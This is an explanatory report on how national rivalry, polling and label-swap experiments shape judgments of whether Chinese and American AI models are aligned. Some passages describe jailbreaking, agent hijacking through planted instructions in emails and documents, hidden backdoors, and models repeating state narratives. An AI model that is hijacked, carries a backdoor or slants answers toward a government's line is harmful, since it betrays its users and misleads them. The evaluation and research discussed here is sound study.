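# How national rivalry shapes public judgments of whether foreign AI models are aligned

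## What it means to call a foreign AI model aligned

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, and people often judge a model by which of the two countries it comes from. They may be judging its quality or price, or its alignment, which means how far its behaviour matches the intentions and interests it ought to serve. This definition leaves open whose intentions and interests count. An American official, a Chinese regulator and a programmer in Nairobi may each answer that differently, and so reach opposite verdicts on the same model without any of them making a mistake.

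A September 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, shows the difficulty. CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its parent agency, NIST, announced the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Among the faults it listed were that the models were easy to jailbreak (to prompt into answering requests their developer trained them to refuse) and that they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, drew one lesson from the whole list, that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A reaction quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) also put both faults in a single sentence about Chinese models.

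Being easy to jailbreak and repeating a state narrative are different faults, and in one respect opposite. A jailbroken model does what the user wants when it should have refused to protect other people, whereas a model that repeats a state narrative fails the user to serve someone else. Fixing one fault would not fix the other. DeepSeek could, for example, train a model to refuse every request for malware without changing its account of Tiananmen Square. Lutnick's lesson also depends on a worry about relying on a foreign supplier, which neither a jailbreak test nor a test of political content can measure.

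### Four questions in one

At least four questions hide inside the claim that a foreign model is, or is not, aligned.

In the most familiar sense of alignment, an aligned model does what its user wants. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes a user's intentions from the user's desires and values, and notes that people can intend things that are misinformed or harmful. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) therefore separates direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates the system, from social alignment, which includes the welfare of everyone the system affects. A model's country of origin has no obvious bearing on direct alignment in most everyday work. If a programmer in Ohio asks a Chinese model to fix a bug and the model fixes it, the model has served that user's intention.

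Calling a model aligned can mean that it resists misuse and attack, which covers two threats with different victims. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the harm falls on others, while in agent hijacking the user is the victim. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by reading email or running code. CAISI describes hijacking as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in material the agent may read, to divert it from its task. CAISI's test builds a simulated office out of synthetic emails, calendar entries and documents, inserts the attack there, and records whether the agent carries out the attacker's task in part or in full. A bank whose trusted staff use a model to sort incoming mail should worry a lot about hijacking and fairly little about jailbreaks, while a government that fears amateur bioweapons has the opposite priorities.

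A model can do well on one measure of alignment and badly on another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against the Chinese model, but that it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

Calling a foreign model "aligned" can be a complaint when the word refers to whose political views the model carries. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points", and CAISI has since published a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored about 26% when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7% when it asked in English. A party official might well regard the 7% as a failure, but for a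 reader who wants a straight account of the disputed subjects, a high score means misalignment.

The US government has political requirements of its own. The same Action Plan recommends that federal agencies contract only with developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that an executive order issued the same day, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", put this into effect. This purchasing rule is much narrower than a censorship law, but it means that a test of political alignment must specify whom the model should be aligned with for American models too.

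One question about a foreign model is who controls its developer, the data and future access. *DeepSeek*, from the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, argues that China's intelligence laws entitle the Chinese Communist Party to data held by companies based there, and that DeepSeek collects a great deal of data. Future access is a separate risk, because a supplier can withdraw a model or raise its price, and a government can order the supplier to stop serving a country. These risks don't depend on what the model writes, and they apply equally to a European ministry that sends its documents to an American company and to a Chinese firm that has built its product on an American model.

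*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) helps explain why the answers differ. It lists ways an assistant can favour one party at another's expense, including the user over society, the developer over the user, and society over the user. An assistant that complies with a jailbreak favours the user over society. Repeating state narratives resembles favouring the developer over the user, with a government behind the developer. A hijacked agent fits none of these cases neatly, because it benefits a stranger.

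### Why a ban need not mean misalignment

On 4 February 2025 the Australian Department of Home Affairs published a direction requiring federal bodies to keep DeepSeek's products off government systems. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* quotes the reasons, which concern only the fourth question: the company's "extensive collection of data" and the exposure of that data to a foreign government's extrajudicial directions, in conflict with Australian law.

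Even if DeepSeek's chatbot had always given accurate, unbiased answers and refused to help criminals, a civil servant who pasted a draft cabinet paper into it would still have sent that paper to a company subject to Chinese law. The chatbot's behavior therefore doesn't affect whether the ban was reasonable. Seventeen days after the ban, the department published a similar direction against Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, although nobody had accused its products of being misaligned.

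The number of governments that have banned DeepSeek is not evidence of how its models behave, though people use it that way. Likewise, good test scores don't rebut such a ban, because they don't address the government's reasons for it. Whether the ban is wise depends on factors such as how sensitive the data is, how likely the foreign state is to want it, and whether the government applies the same standard to suppliers from friendlier countries.

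A state that can demand a company's data can presumably also demand changes to its model, so control and behaviour can't be separated completely. This is the best reason for considering the four questions together. State control gives grounds for doubt about behaviour that nobody has tested or that the developer might introduce later, but a ban is still not a finding about the model that exists now.

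### The same model in two places

What it means to call a foreign model aligned depends largely on where the model runs. People use a hosted model through the developer's app or servers, so the developer receives their data. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. DeepSeek offers both under one name, and people arguing about "DeepSeek" often don't specify which they mean.

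Some of the law is more careful and recognizes that a model's risk depends on where it runs. The South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 4* bans DeepSeek's apps and web services but exempts open-source language models that an agency runs on a government system with suitable precautions, provided that the entire codebase is open to inspection. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* uses the same wording. The codebase condition may be hard to meet if read strictly, because developers who publish weights usually withhold their training data and much of their training code.

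When an American company runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, prompts and documents go to that company, and an ordinary installation sends nothing to the developer. The developer cannot switch the copy off or quietly replace it. Most of the fourth question therefore no longer applies, though the company still depends on the developer for future models. The Action Plan itself recommends open-weight models on these grounds for businesses and governments whose data is too sensitive to send to an outside vendor.

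What a developer trains into a model's weights stays there when others download the model. A weakness to hijacking carries over, as would a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Political influence can also carry over. *Guided Intelligence*, published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance of opinion embedded in them.

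Open weights increase the risk of misuse because whoever runs the model can remove its refusals altogether, even if it resists jailbreak prompts well. CAISI makes this point about GLM-5.2 and treats its prompt-based results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The hosted version of a model may also have safety or censorship filters that the download lacks. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, and cautions that tests of the developer's service might produce different results, especially on security and safeguards. Findings about the weights are therefore weak evidence about the hosted version, and vice versa.

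Calling a model "Chinese" or "American" can be inexact, because a model developed in one country may draw on models from another. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can carry behaviors across a border. According to company disclosures reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, some of the web pages used to train DeepSeek's V3 base model contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. DeepSeek denies that it deliberately included such material in the last phase of that training. Behaviors can also pass from Chinese models to American products when an American firm adapts a Chinese open-weight model and sells the result under its own brand.

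### What consumer research knows about labels

Marketing scholars have studied this kind of judgment for decades as the country-of-origin effect. Verlegh reports in *The Psychology of Country-of-Origin Effects* that people rate identical products differently depending on the country label, even when they have other information, and that they rely on the label most when information is scarce or they are paying little attention. Attachment to one's own country tends to raise ratings of domestic goods more than it lowers ratings of foreign ones, but hostility from political, military or economic conflict does lower ratings of foreign goods. In some developing economies, the bias favours foreign products.

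People's willingness to buy a foreign product can differ from their judgment of its quality. In *The animosity model of foreign product purchase*, Klein, Ettenson and Morris studied Chinese consumers' attitudes to Japan and found that animosity affected purchases independently of what consumers thought of the goods. *A Meta-Analysis of Country-of-Origin Effects* pooled 69 studies and found larger effects when participants read a description of a product than when they had the product itself, and when country was the only cue. A survey question about "Chinese AI" gives respondents a description and a single cue, so the label's effect is probably at its largest there.

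The phrase "country-of-origin effect" has lately acquired a second meaning. Manor (2025), in *AI's Country-of-Origin Effect*, asked ChatGPT, the French model Mistral and DeepSeek why America supports Ukraine, and used the phrase for the differences in their answers. The older meaning refers to an effect on people's judgments. The term "label effect" distinguishes this from Manor's usage and means the change in a judgment when only the stated country of origin changes and the model's behaviour stays the same.

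### When a judgment tracks behaviour

A judgment tracks a model's behaviour if it changes when the behaviour changes under a fixed label, and stays the same when only the label changes. The second condition does not apply if the label carries information about something nobody has tested.

The exception needs care, because it can excuse almost anything. A model's country label should change a judge's estimate of the probability of some untested behaviour, such as a backdoor, only as far as knowing the country improves a prediction already based on test results. Showing that it does requires evidence, not just suspicion. The label should also count for less as further testing settles more of what was unknown. Someone whose distrust stays the same however much testing is done is no longer using the label as information.

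Suppose two groups read the same worked solution to an arithmetic problem, one labelled as the work of a Chinese model and the other as the work of an American model. Both groups can check whether the solution is right from the text alone, so any gap between their judgments of it is a failure to track behaviour. But if they are asked whether they would let the model run a company's payroll, they have seen only one answer and must guess how the model would behave in other cases. Some gap might then be reasonable, but its size should depend on how Chinese and American models really differ, which the groups cannot determine by introspection.

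CAISI's findings on price give a small example of the first condition. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model did comparable work for 35% less, on average, than DeepSeek's best model. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. The verdict changed with the model, even though the label stayed the same. This example concerns price rather than alignment, and it doesn't address the second condition, where the label can affect the choice of what to measure before any scoring begins. For example, a test built around one party's talking points cannot detect any other party's.

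No single kind of evidence covers both conditions. Opinion surveys record how much people trust models from different countries, but a respondent who distrusts Chinese AI may have any of the four questions in mind. Experiments that keep the answer the same and change only the country name measure the label effect directly. Download and traffic records show whether distrust stops people from using a model, and the texts of bans show the grounds on which governments act. All these judgments ought to track how the models behave, and evidence of that has to come from government and independent tests of security, political content and unsafe conduct. Research on hidden behaviour helps show how much those tests can miss, and therefore how much weight people can fairly give a country label. An audit that both the US and Chinese governments could believe would reduce the need to rely on the label.

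## What opinion surveys show about trust in foreign models

A pollster can ask people which country leads in AI, whether they would trust a model from China, or whether they trust the Chinese government to regulate AI. The same person may answer these questions quite differently, and only the second directly measures trust in foreign models.

### Ahead in the race, behind in trust

The London consultancy Public First asked about AI models in a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, published in June 2026. The countries were Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam (GZERO Media, 2026). Public First did not poll in China.

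In 11 of these countries, people put China ahead of the United States in AI capability and innovation. The exceptions are Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). The size of China's lead is less clear. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a clear majority in all 11, but the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives only "at least 40%" for Canada, Britain and France, which may not be a majority.

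The ranking for trust was different. People trusted models from their own country most, then Japan's, with American models just behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reports net trust (the percentage who trust a country's models minus the percentage who distrust them) of +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China, which came tenth. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust, so the −8 averages sharply opposed views and does not describe a typical respondent. The Next Web reports that 19% of non-Americans did not trust an American model, though most people who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

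Japan came first, but few people outside Japan have knowingly used a Japanese chatbot, so respondents in Lagos or Warsaw can hardly have based their trust on how one behaves. They were more likely rating Japan, or Japanese companies in general. Experience probably also explains little of the preference for domestic models in countries such as Mexico and South Africa, where few respondents can have used a domestic chatbot much.

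People's preference for domestic products extends beyond AI. Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust every year, asks people about companies based in various countries, and Edelman (2026) calls the gap between ratings of domestic and foreign companies the "domestic trust advantage". China's low standing abroad also predates its well-known chatbots. Edelman (2024) found that 30% of respondents outside China trusted Chinese companies to do what is right, while 53% of non-Americans trusted American companies and 62% of non-Germans trusted German ones. In Southeast Asia, however, 58% trusted Chinese companies and 53% trusted American ones. Public First's results may therefore partly reflect a ranking of countries that people held before they had heard of DeepSeek.

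Concern about where data is stored also makes the trust figures hard to interpret. More than three-quarters of Public First's respondents thought it important to keep their data inside their own country. Someone with this concern could refuse to use DeepSeek's app but be content to use the same model on a domestic server. If they answered a question about trusting "Chinese models", their answer would reflect the refusal but would not show that they accept the model itself.

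The answers on capability were also a poor guide to how the models performed. The Next Web cites Stanford's AI Index as finding that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to a few percentage points, with the American models still ahead. On Code Arena, which ranks models by their web-development work, Chinese models held eighth and ninth place that month, and Anthropic's models filled the rest of the top ten.

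Polls disagree on whether Americans think the United States or China is ahead in AI. Public First found that 51% of Americans put their own country ahead and 24% put China ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports nearly the reverse from a survey of 3,488 adults that same June: 36% thought China was more advanced and 12% the United States. Another 18% called the two about equal, and 33% were not sure. Pew's extra answer options alone don't explain the conflict, because options like "not sure" normally draw people away from both countries, and Pew's share for China was higher than Public First's. The two pollsters may have reached different kinds of people. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which gives nearly every American adult a chance of selection.

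### Trust in governments to regulate AI

The largest cross-national survey on rivalry and AI asked about regulators, not models. In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries how far they trusted each of four powers to regulate AI effectively: the United States, China, the European Union (EU) and the respondent's own country. Outside the United States it interviewed 28,333 adults, mostly by telephone or face to face. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, give the share in each country with "a lot of" or "some" trust, of which these are a selection:

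| Respondents in | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Canada | 64% | 57% | 33% | 17% |
| France | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
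| Mexico | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| South Africa | 64% | 42% | 50% | 57% |
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |

Individual countries often differed from the medians. People commonly trusted their own country most, but not everywhere. Nigerians trusted both the United States and China far more than their own country, and Greeks and Kenyans also put their own country last. In six countries, more people trusted China than the United States: Indonesia, South Africa, Mexico, Turkey, Argentina and, by a single point, Italy. The French trusted the two almost equally.

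People may give a country a low score here without objecting to its models. A German who doubts that the US government will regulate AI well may think Claude is an excellent assistant, or may distrust the government because it leaves American companies alone.

People's trust in a country to regulate AI follows their general opinion of that country. In Turkey, 55% of those with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those with an unfavourable view. For the United States, the figures were 57% and 12%. Trust also varies with domestic politics. In Australia, 53% of people on the ideological right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% on the left. Both groups can use the same American chatbots, so the models' behaviour seems unlikely to explain the 38-point gap.

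*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China. Respondents in each country trusted their own government most on global AI governance and the rival government least. The European Union, technology firms and research institutes fell in between.

If people were judging which government would be the better steward of AI for the whole world, Americans and Chinese with the same information ought to lean the same way. If each public is judging which government will look after its own interests, we would expect opposite rankings, and both publics could be right. Judging by self-interest is reasonable, but an outsider can learn almost nothing from those answers about the quality of either government's regulation, let alone about a model.

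Li also found that people who consider AI good for society and favour international cooperation trust nearly everyone more, including the rival, and suggests that talk of shared benefits may help close the gap. Similarly, Poushter and colleagues found that in Mexico 56% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted China to regulate it, compared with 32% of those who were mainly concerned. But some people give high ratings to whatever a pollster names, which would produce the same correlation. A one-time survey also cannot show that hearing about shared benefits would change anyone's mind.

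Pew's figures on regulation are probably out of date, because opinion of the two countries has changed a lot since. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) shows views of China improving and views of the United States worsening across 20 countries polled every year since 2023. According to Michigan Public (2026), people in 25 of the 36 countries and territories in Pew's 2026 survey viewed China more favourably than the United States, while people in only six viewed the United States more favourably. If trust in regulators still follows general opinion, the American lead of 37% to 27% may have shrunk or disappeared.

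Trust in American products, however, did not fall along with America's reputation. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini had risen over the year in nearly every market it tracks, with net trust averaging about +50 in Africa, South America and Asia. Public First also found American models well ahead of Chinese ones in June 2026. A plausible explanation is that people who use a product can judge it by more than its country. That would fit the consumer research finding that country labels matter most when they are the only cue. It would also explain Japan's high score, since most respondents had only the country to judge Japanese models by. This is only a guess, though, because none of these polls compared users of a model with non-users who held the same view of its country.

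### Chinese users who know both kinds of model

Between February and April 2025, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed adults in mainland China who had used at least one domestic and one international AI product in the previous three months. Of the 476 people surveyed for *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, 405 passed an attention check, and each of them rated both DeepSeek and ChatGPT on five-point scales.

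The ratings measured two kinds of trust, which Huang and colleagues call cognitive and affective. Cognitive trust is close to functionality trust, the belief that a model is competent and works well. One item covered whether the model operates accurately and reliably. Affective trust is closer to human-like trust, the belief that a model is honest and well-meaning, but the match is loose because a person can find a chatbot comforting without believing what it writes. The affective items covered whether users would share their emotional state with the model and whether it responds with empathy.

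Chinese users saw DeepSeek and ChatGPT as almost equally competent but felt noticeably warmer towards DeepSeek, the Chinese model. DeepSeek's average for cognitive trust was 3.58 against ChatGPT's 3.50, a very small effect (Cohen's d, the gap measured in standard deviations, was 0.13). For affective trust, the averages were 3.44 and 3.18, with a d of 0.38.

Huang and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for age, gender, student status and trust in institutions. The coefficient for the choice of model was 0.041 for cognitive trust and 0.131 for affective trust. These are exactly half the gaps in the averages, as happens when a two-way choice goes into a regression on a standardised scale, so the gaps are the same and the controls explained none of them. The controls could hardly have explained any, because every respondent rated both models, and a person's age, for example, is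 the same in both ratings.

Trust in institutions made a bigger difference. The questionnaire asked, for example, whether the government genuinely implements its AI policies and whether the officials in charge are trustworthy. The estimates below compare people one standard deviation below the average on these questions with people one standard deviation above it:

| Kind of trust | Trust in institutions | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Gap |
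|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive | High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Affective | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective | High | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

Among people who doubt Chinese institutions, DeepSeek's advantage over ChatGPT almost disappears. Huang and colleagues explain this with what they call an institutional prism. In their account, people who trust the state take its approval of a domestic model as a reason to trust the model, while people who don't trust the state turn to foreign models because they seem independent of it. The data support only the first half of this explanation, because users with low institutional trust rated the two models about equally instead of preferring ChatGPT. People who trusted Chinese institutions also rated ChatGPT higher than the doubters did. A simpler explanation is that some people are more trusting in general,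 and they trust domestic products especially.

The paper also suggests that users who trust the state excuse a domestic model's censorship as a form of protection. This may be true, but none of the paper's variables concern censorship, and users who had never encountered any could have given the same ratings.

None of this isolates the effect of the label. DeepSeek and ChatGPT are different products, and people in mainland China have to reach ChatGPT through VPNs or mirror services, an inconvenience that could lower their opinion of it. The averages for students and non-students imply that about two-thirds of the sample were students, with an average age of 19. The survey also left out people who use only domestic models. If some of them avoid ChatGPT because they distrust it, the gap among all Chinese users is larger than the one Huang and colleagues measured.

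Interviews better explain the reasons behind such scores. *Which AI do you trust?*, published in Melbourne Asia Review, draws on interviews with 20 regular AI users in Shanghai between January and March 2025. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese tools such as Doubao, DeepSeek or ERNIE Bot. Their reasons were rarely technical. A teacher compared choosing Doubao for lesson planning to "supporting our own team". An office worker wanted her data to stay in China because she could defend her rights as a citizen there if something went wrong, but would not know whom to call about a leak in the United States.

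This is much the same worry about a foreign state that led Australia to ban DeepSeek from government systems, seen from the other side.

Several interviewees trusted different models for different purposes. One graduate student used DeepSeek because ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government, but she used ChatGPT to complain about her university because the Chinese government would not find out. A lawyer said that domestic models gave him "template-like" answers about the government's shortcomings, while ChatGPT offered specific criticisms. If a survey asked the student which model she trusts more, either answer would misrepresent her. Interviews with twenty people from one rich city cannot show how common her reasoning is, but they do show that people can prefer domestic models while having a low opinion of their candour.

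### Why China's high trust in AI is a different matter

Discussions of AI and public opinion often cite a much larger gap between China and the United States. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) found that 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025. Trust was 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, and 36% in the United Kingdom.

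Edelman asked how much people trusted artificial intelligence as a technology, without naming a country or model. A respondent in Chengdu may well have thought of DeepSeek, and one in Chicago of ChatGPT. If so, the low American figure mostly reflects opinions of American products. The high Chinese figure is compatible with any opinion of American products, because someone could trust AI in general on the strength of domestic models and still refuse to use a foreign one.

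Chinese respondents also gave high ratings to nearly everyone Edelman asked about. For example, 83% trusted chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI, compared with 27% of Americans. Part of the gap may therefore have little to do with AI. Edelman asked respondents in the other four countries whether they trusted government leaders on the subject, but did not ask this in China.

Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that Chinese acceptance of AI should not be taken at face value. For example, she describes how the authorities deleted law professor Lao Dongyan's posts and suspended her account after she warned about state surveillance. The state has also censored articles that urged it to allow foreign AI tools, so a Chinese survey respondent who wants unrestricted access to ChatGPT has some reason not to say so.

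Guarded answers would raise the averages, and they could also produce some of the link between trusting the state and preferring the domestic model. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, a cautious person might overstate trust in both the officials who govern AI and DeepSeek, while a more outspoken person might overstate neither. Huang and colleagues kept their questionnaire anonymous to reduce this kind of problem, and the Shanghai lawyer was evidently willing to criticise, so it would be a mistake to dismiss every Chinese answer as fear. These data do not show how large the distortion is.

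A more basic limit applies to the surveys in both the United States and China: they did not show respondents any model output. Public First's respondents rated Chinese models without reading anything the models had written. Huang and colleagues' respondents had used AI products from both countries, but nobody recorded which versions they used or what answers they got. If distrust of Chinese models fell next year, a poll could not show whether the models had improved or China had become more popular. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to show people the same output under randomly assigned country labels.

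## Experiments that change only the country label

In April 2026, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst gave 403 US adults the same chatbot and randomly assigned each to hear that it was American or Chinese (*The persuasive power of large language models*, 2026). Any difference between the two groups that is too large to be chance therefore comes from the label.

### One chatbot under two names

Participants first rated how much they agreed with one of two claims, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. They then read a short introduction to a new AI model, called either DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or ZhengheAI, from a Chinese company. The wording was otherwise the same. Both models were fictitious, and everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, made by the American company OpenAI. Participants rated how much they trusted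 the model, then debated the claim with it for three rounds. The researchers had instructed it to argue against each participant's position.

Before the debate, people who thought the model was Chinese rated its honesty and intentions (human-like trust) about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than people who thought it was American (d = 0.26, p = .009). If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who saw the American label would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Most of the variation in trust was therefore unrelated to the label.

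Ratings of its competence (functionality trust) did not differ between the groups (p = .976). The introduction may partly explain this, because it described the model to both groups as state-of-the-art and at the forefront of its country's research, so participants did not have to guess the model's quality from its nationality. The introduction gave no similar assurance about the developer's honesty, so the country was almost the only clue to how honest the developer was.

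The label also made no detectable difference to persuasion. Liu and colleagues scored attitudes from 0 to 100, with higher scores closer to the position the chatbot argued for. The average rose from 25.4 before the debate to 35.8 after it. Some of that rise might have happened without the debate, because people who give a strong answer often give a milder one when asked again, and the experiment had no group that skipped the debate. But this would affect scores equally under both labels.

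The transcripts show the same pattern. Participants made about three times as many explicit concessions in the later rounds as in the first, at similar rates under both labels. Only ten of their 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, six under the Chinese label and four under the American one. After the debate, the two groups' ratings of the chatbot's objectivity did not differ detectably. But Liu and colleagues did not measure human-like trust again, so three rounds of polite argument may have closed the gap, or people may have yielded to a chatbot whose motives they still doubted.

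Liu and colleagues expected the Chinese label to matter most to people high in collective narcissism, an inflated belief in the greatness of one's own group combined with sensitivity to slights against it. These people changed their minds less than others did (p = .028), but the label made no detectable difference to their resistance (p = .845), so they seem to have been harder to persuade in general.

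In an exploratory analysis, people who debated surveillance with the "Chinese" model moved further towards its position if they thought it more competent, but less if they thought it more sincere. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who see a foreign AI's intentions as sincere may start to wonder whose interests those intentions serve. The pattern appeared in only one of four groups, and they ran the analysis after their planned explanation had failed, so it is a hypothesis for another experiment to test.

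### How much the null result rules out

A study can find no difference either because none exists or because the study is too small to detect it. Liu and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test to check whether the difference in persuasion was small enough to fall within limits they set. The limits were d = ±0.28, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, and the difference fell within them (p = .037).

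Those limits are fairly wide. The reported effect size implies that individual attitude changes had a standard deviation of about 17.6 points, so 0.28 of a standard deviation is about five points, or nearly half the average shift. If the chatbot moved people by 12 points under the American label and 9 under the Chinese label, it would be a quarter less persuasive under the Chinese label, and this test could not have ruled out that difference.

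Liu and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 12, which means that their data are 12 times as likely if the label makes no difference as under the alternative that it does. That alternative spreads probability across large effects as well as small ones, so the calculation tends to favour no difference even when there is a small real effect. With 403 people, even an observed gap of three points would have given a factor of nearly 5 in favour of no difference. The same formula gives a factor of only about 1.5 in favour of the gap in human-like trust, so the evidence for that gap is weaker than its p-value suggests.

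The evidence is also weaker for surveillance (a Bayes factor of 3.5) than for social media (14), even though surveillance is the political topic, where a rival's label ought to matter most.

The way participants were excluded may also have biased the comparison. Liu and colleagues dropped 40 of their 443 participants for failing to recall the model's name or country. The message counts imply that 181 people remained in the American group and 222 in the Chinese group. If the groups began about equal in size, nearly everyone dropped had seen the American label, perhaps because an American chatbot is less memorable. If the label affected who was dropped, the remaining groups may not be comparable. Uneven assignment at the start could also explain the numbers, and the direction of any bias is hard to determine.

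This imprecision matters when comparing the result with an experiment that found a large effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct 2,144 Americans' mistaken economic beliefs, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some people first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from that party. The warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). People who saw the warning also wrote more and argued back more.

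Liu and colleagues suggest that China feels more remote to Americans than the opposing party does. That may be right, but the two results hardly conflict. A 28% reduction in Liu and colleagues' experiment would have been about three points, and a study of that size had roughly a 40% chance of detecting it. The messages also differed, because DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that the chatbot was biased against their side, whereas a country label leaves people to work out what the developer might want. We can't tell which difference matters more until someone tests a Chinese label with and without an explicit warning that the model favours Beijing.

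### Other judgments, other label effects

*The Domestic AI Advantage* (Shen, Hu and Liang, 2026) reports four studies of whether consumers would adopt content generated by a domestic or a foreign AI. Consumers preferred the domestic AI's content when it was about their own country, but had no preference when it was about a foreign country. Shen and colleagues attribute this to a belief that a domestic AI handles domestic matters better. The advantage shrank when efforts were made to localise the foreign AI.

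This complicates the idea that country labels don't affect perceived competence. Liu and colleagues asked about competence in general, and their debate topics required no special knowledge of either country. A question about local tax rules or where to eat in one's home town might have produced a gap in functionality trust. It is also reasonable to start by assuming that a model knows its home country better, because its training data may well cover that country better, and anyone who checks a few answers can correct the assumption. General hostility to a rival would have lowered the foreign AI's appeal for both kinds of content.

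Origin may have a stronger effect on attitudes to regulation. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a 2025 conference poster, Zhang and Zu describe a technology such as AI to respondents, varying how advanced it is and who owns it, and ask whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. The design resembles a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a product at once to see which ones affect people's choices.

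In Zhang and Zu's pilot with 199 Americans, foreign ownership lowered support for encouraging the technology's use by 0.58 points in one analysis, about half a standard deviation, and by a statistically insignificant 0.39 in another. Support barely changed with how advanced the technology was (0.02 points). The pilot is too small for firm conclusions, and the direction of its results for friendly and competing countries depends on how they are summarised. Zhang and Zu plan to survey 2,200 people each in the United States and China.

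Edmund Cheng's *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (2026) proposes that one set of nationalist feelings can produce both rejection of foreign AI and enthusiasm for domestic AI. Cheng calls this techno-nationalism and describes three studies of it:

- An analysis of social media posts compares reactions to a domestic hardware company under sanctions, a well-known foreign AI and a celebrated domestic AI. Stories of victimhood from the sanctions carried over into discussion of the foreign AI, while people discussed the domestic one in terms of breakthroughs and pride.
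- In a survey experiment, messages about a technological threat significantly lowered positive feelings towards the foreign AI.
- A labelling experiment holds performance constant and attributes an identical model to the home country, a rival power or an international open-source community.

Cheng concludes that people judge AI by its geopolitical identity as well as its capabilities, but the abstract gives no effect sizes and does not name the country studied. The labelling experiment is still useful because it includes an open-source version, which can help show whether people are rewarding the domestic version or punishing the rival's. The gap between those two would be a penalty for the rival if people rated the open-source version as highly as the domestic one, and a bonus for the home side if they rated it as low as the rival's. The survey experiment, by contrast, changes a message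 about threat, so its result resembles DiGiuseppe and Robison's more than a pure label effect.

### Why trust moves more than persuasion

Country labels may matter most when people cannot check something for themselves. Someone reading an argument about surveillance can judge whether it makes sense, so a country name adds little. But nobody can see a developer's motives in three rounds of chat, so people may infer them from their opinion of the country. If so, labels should affect feelings and presumed motives more than persuasion or perceived general competence, which is roughly what these experiments found. The Chinese users surveyed by Huang and colleagues also preferred DeepSeek more strongly in their feelings than in their competence ratings, although they were rating two different products.

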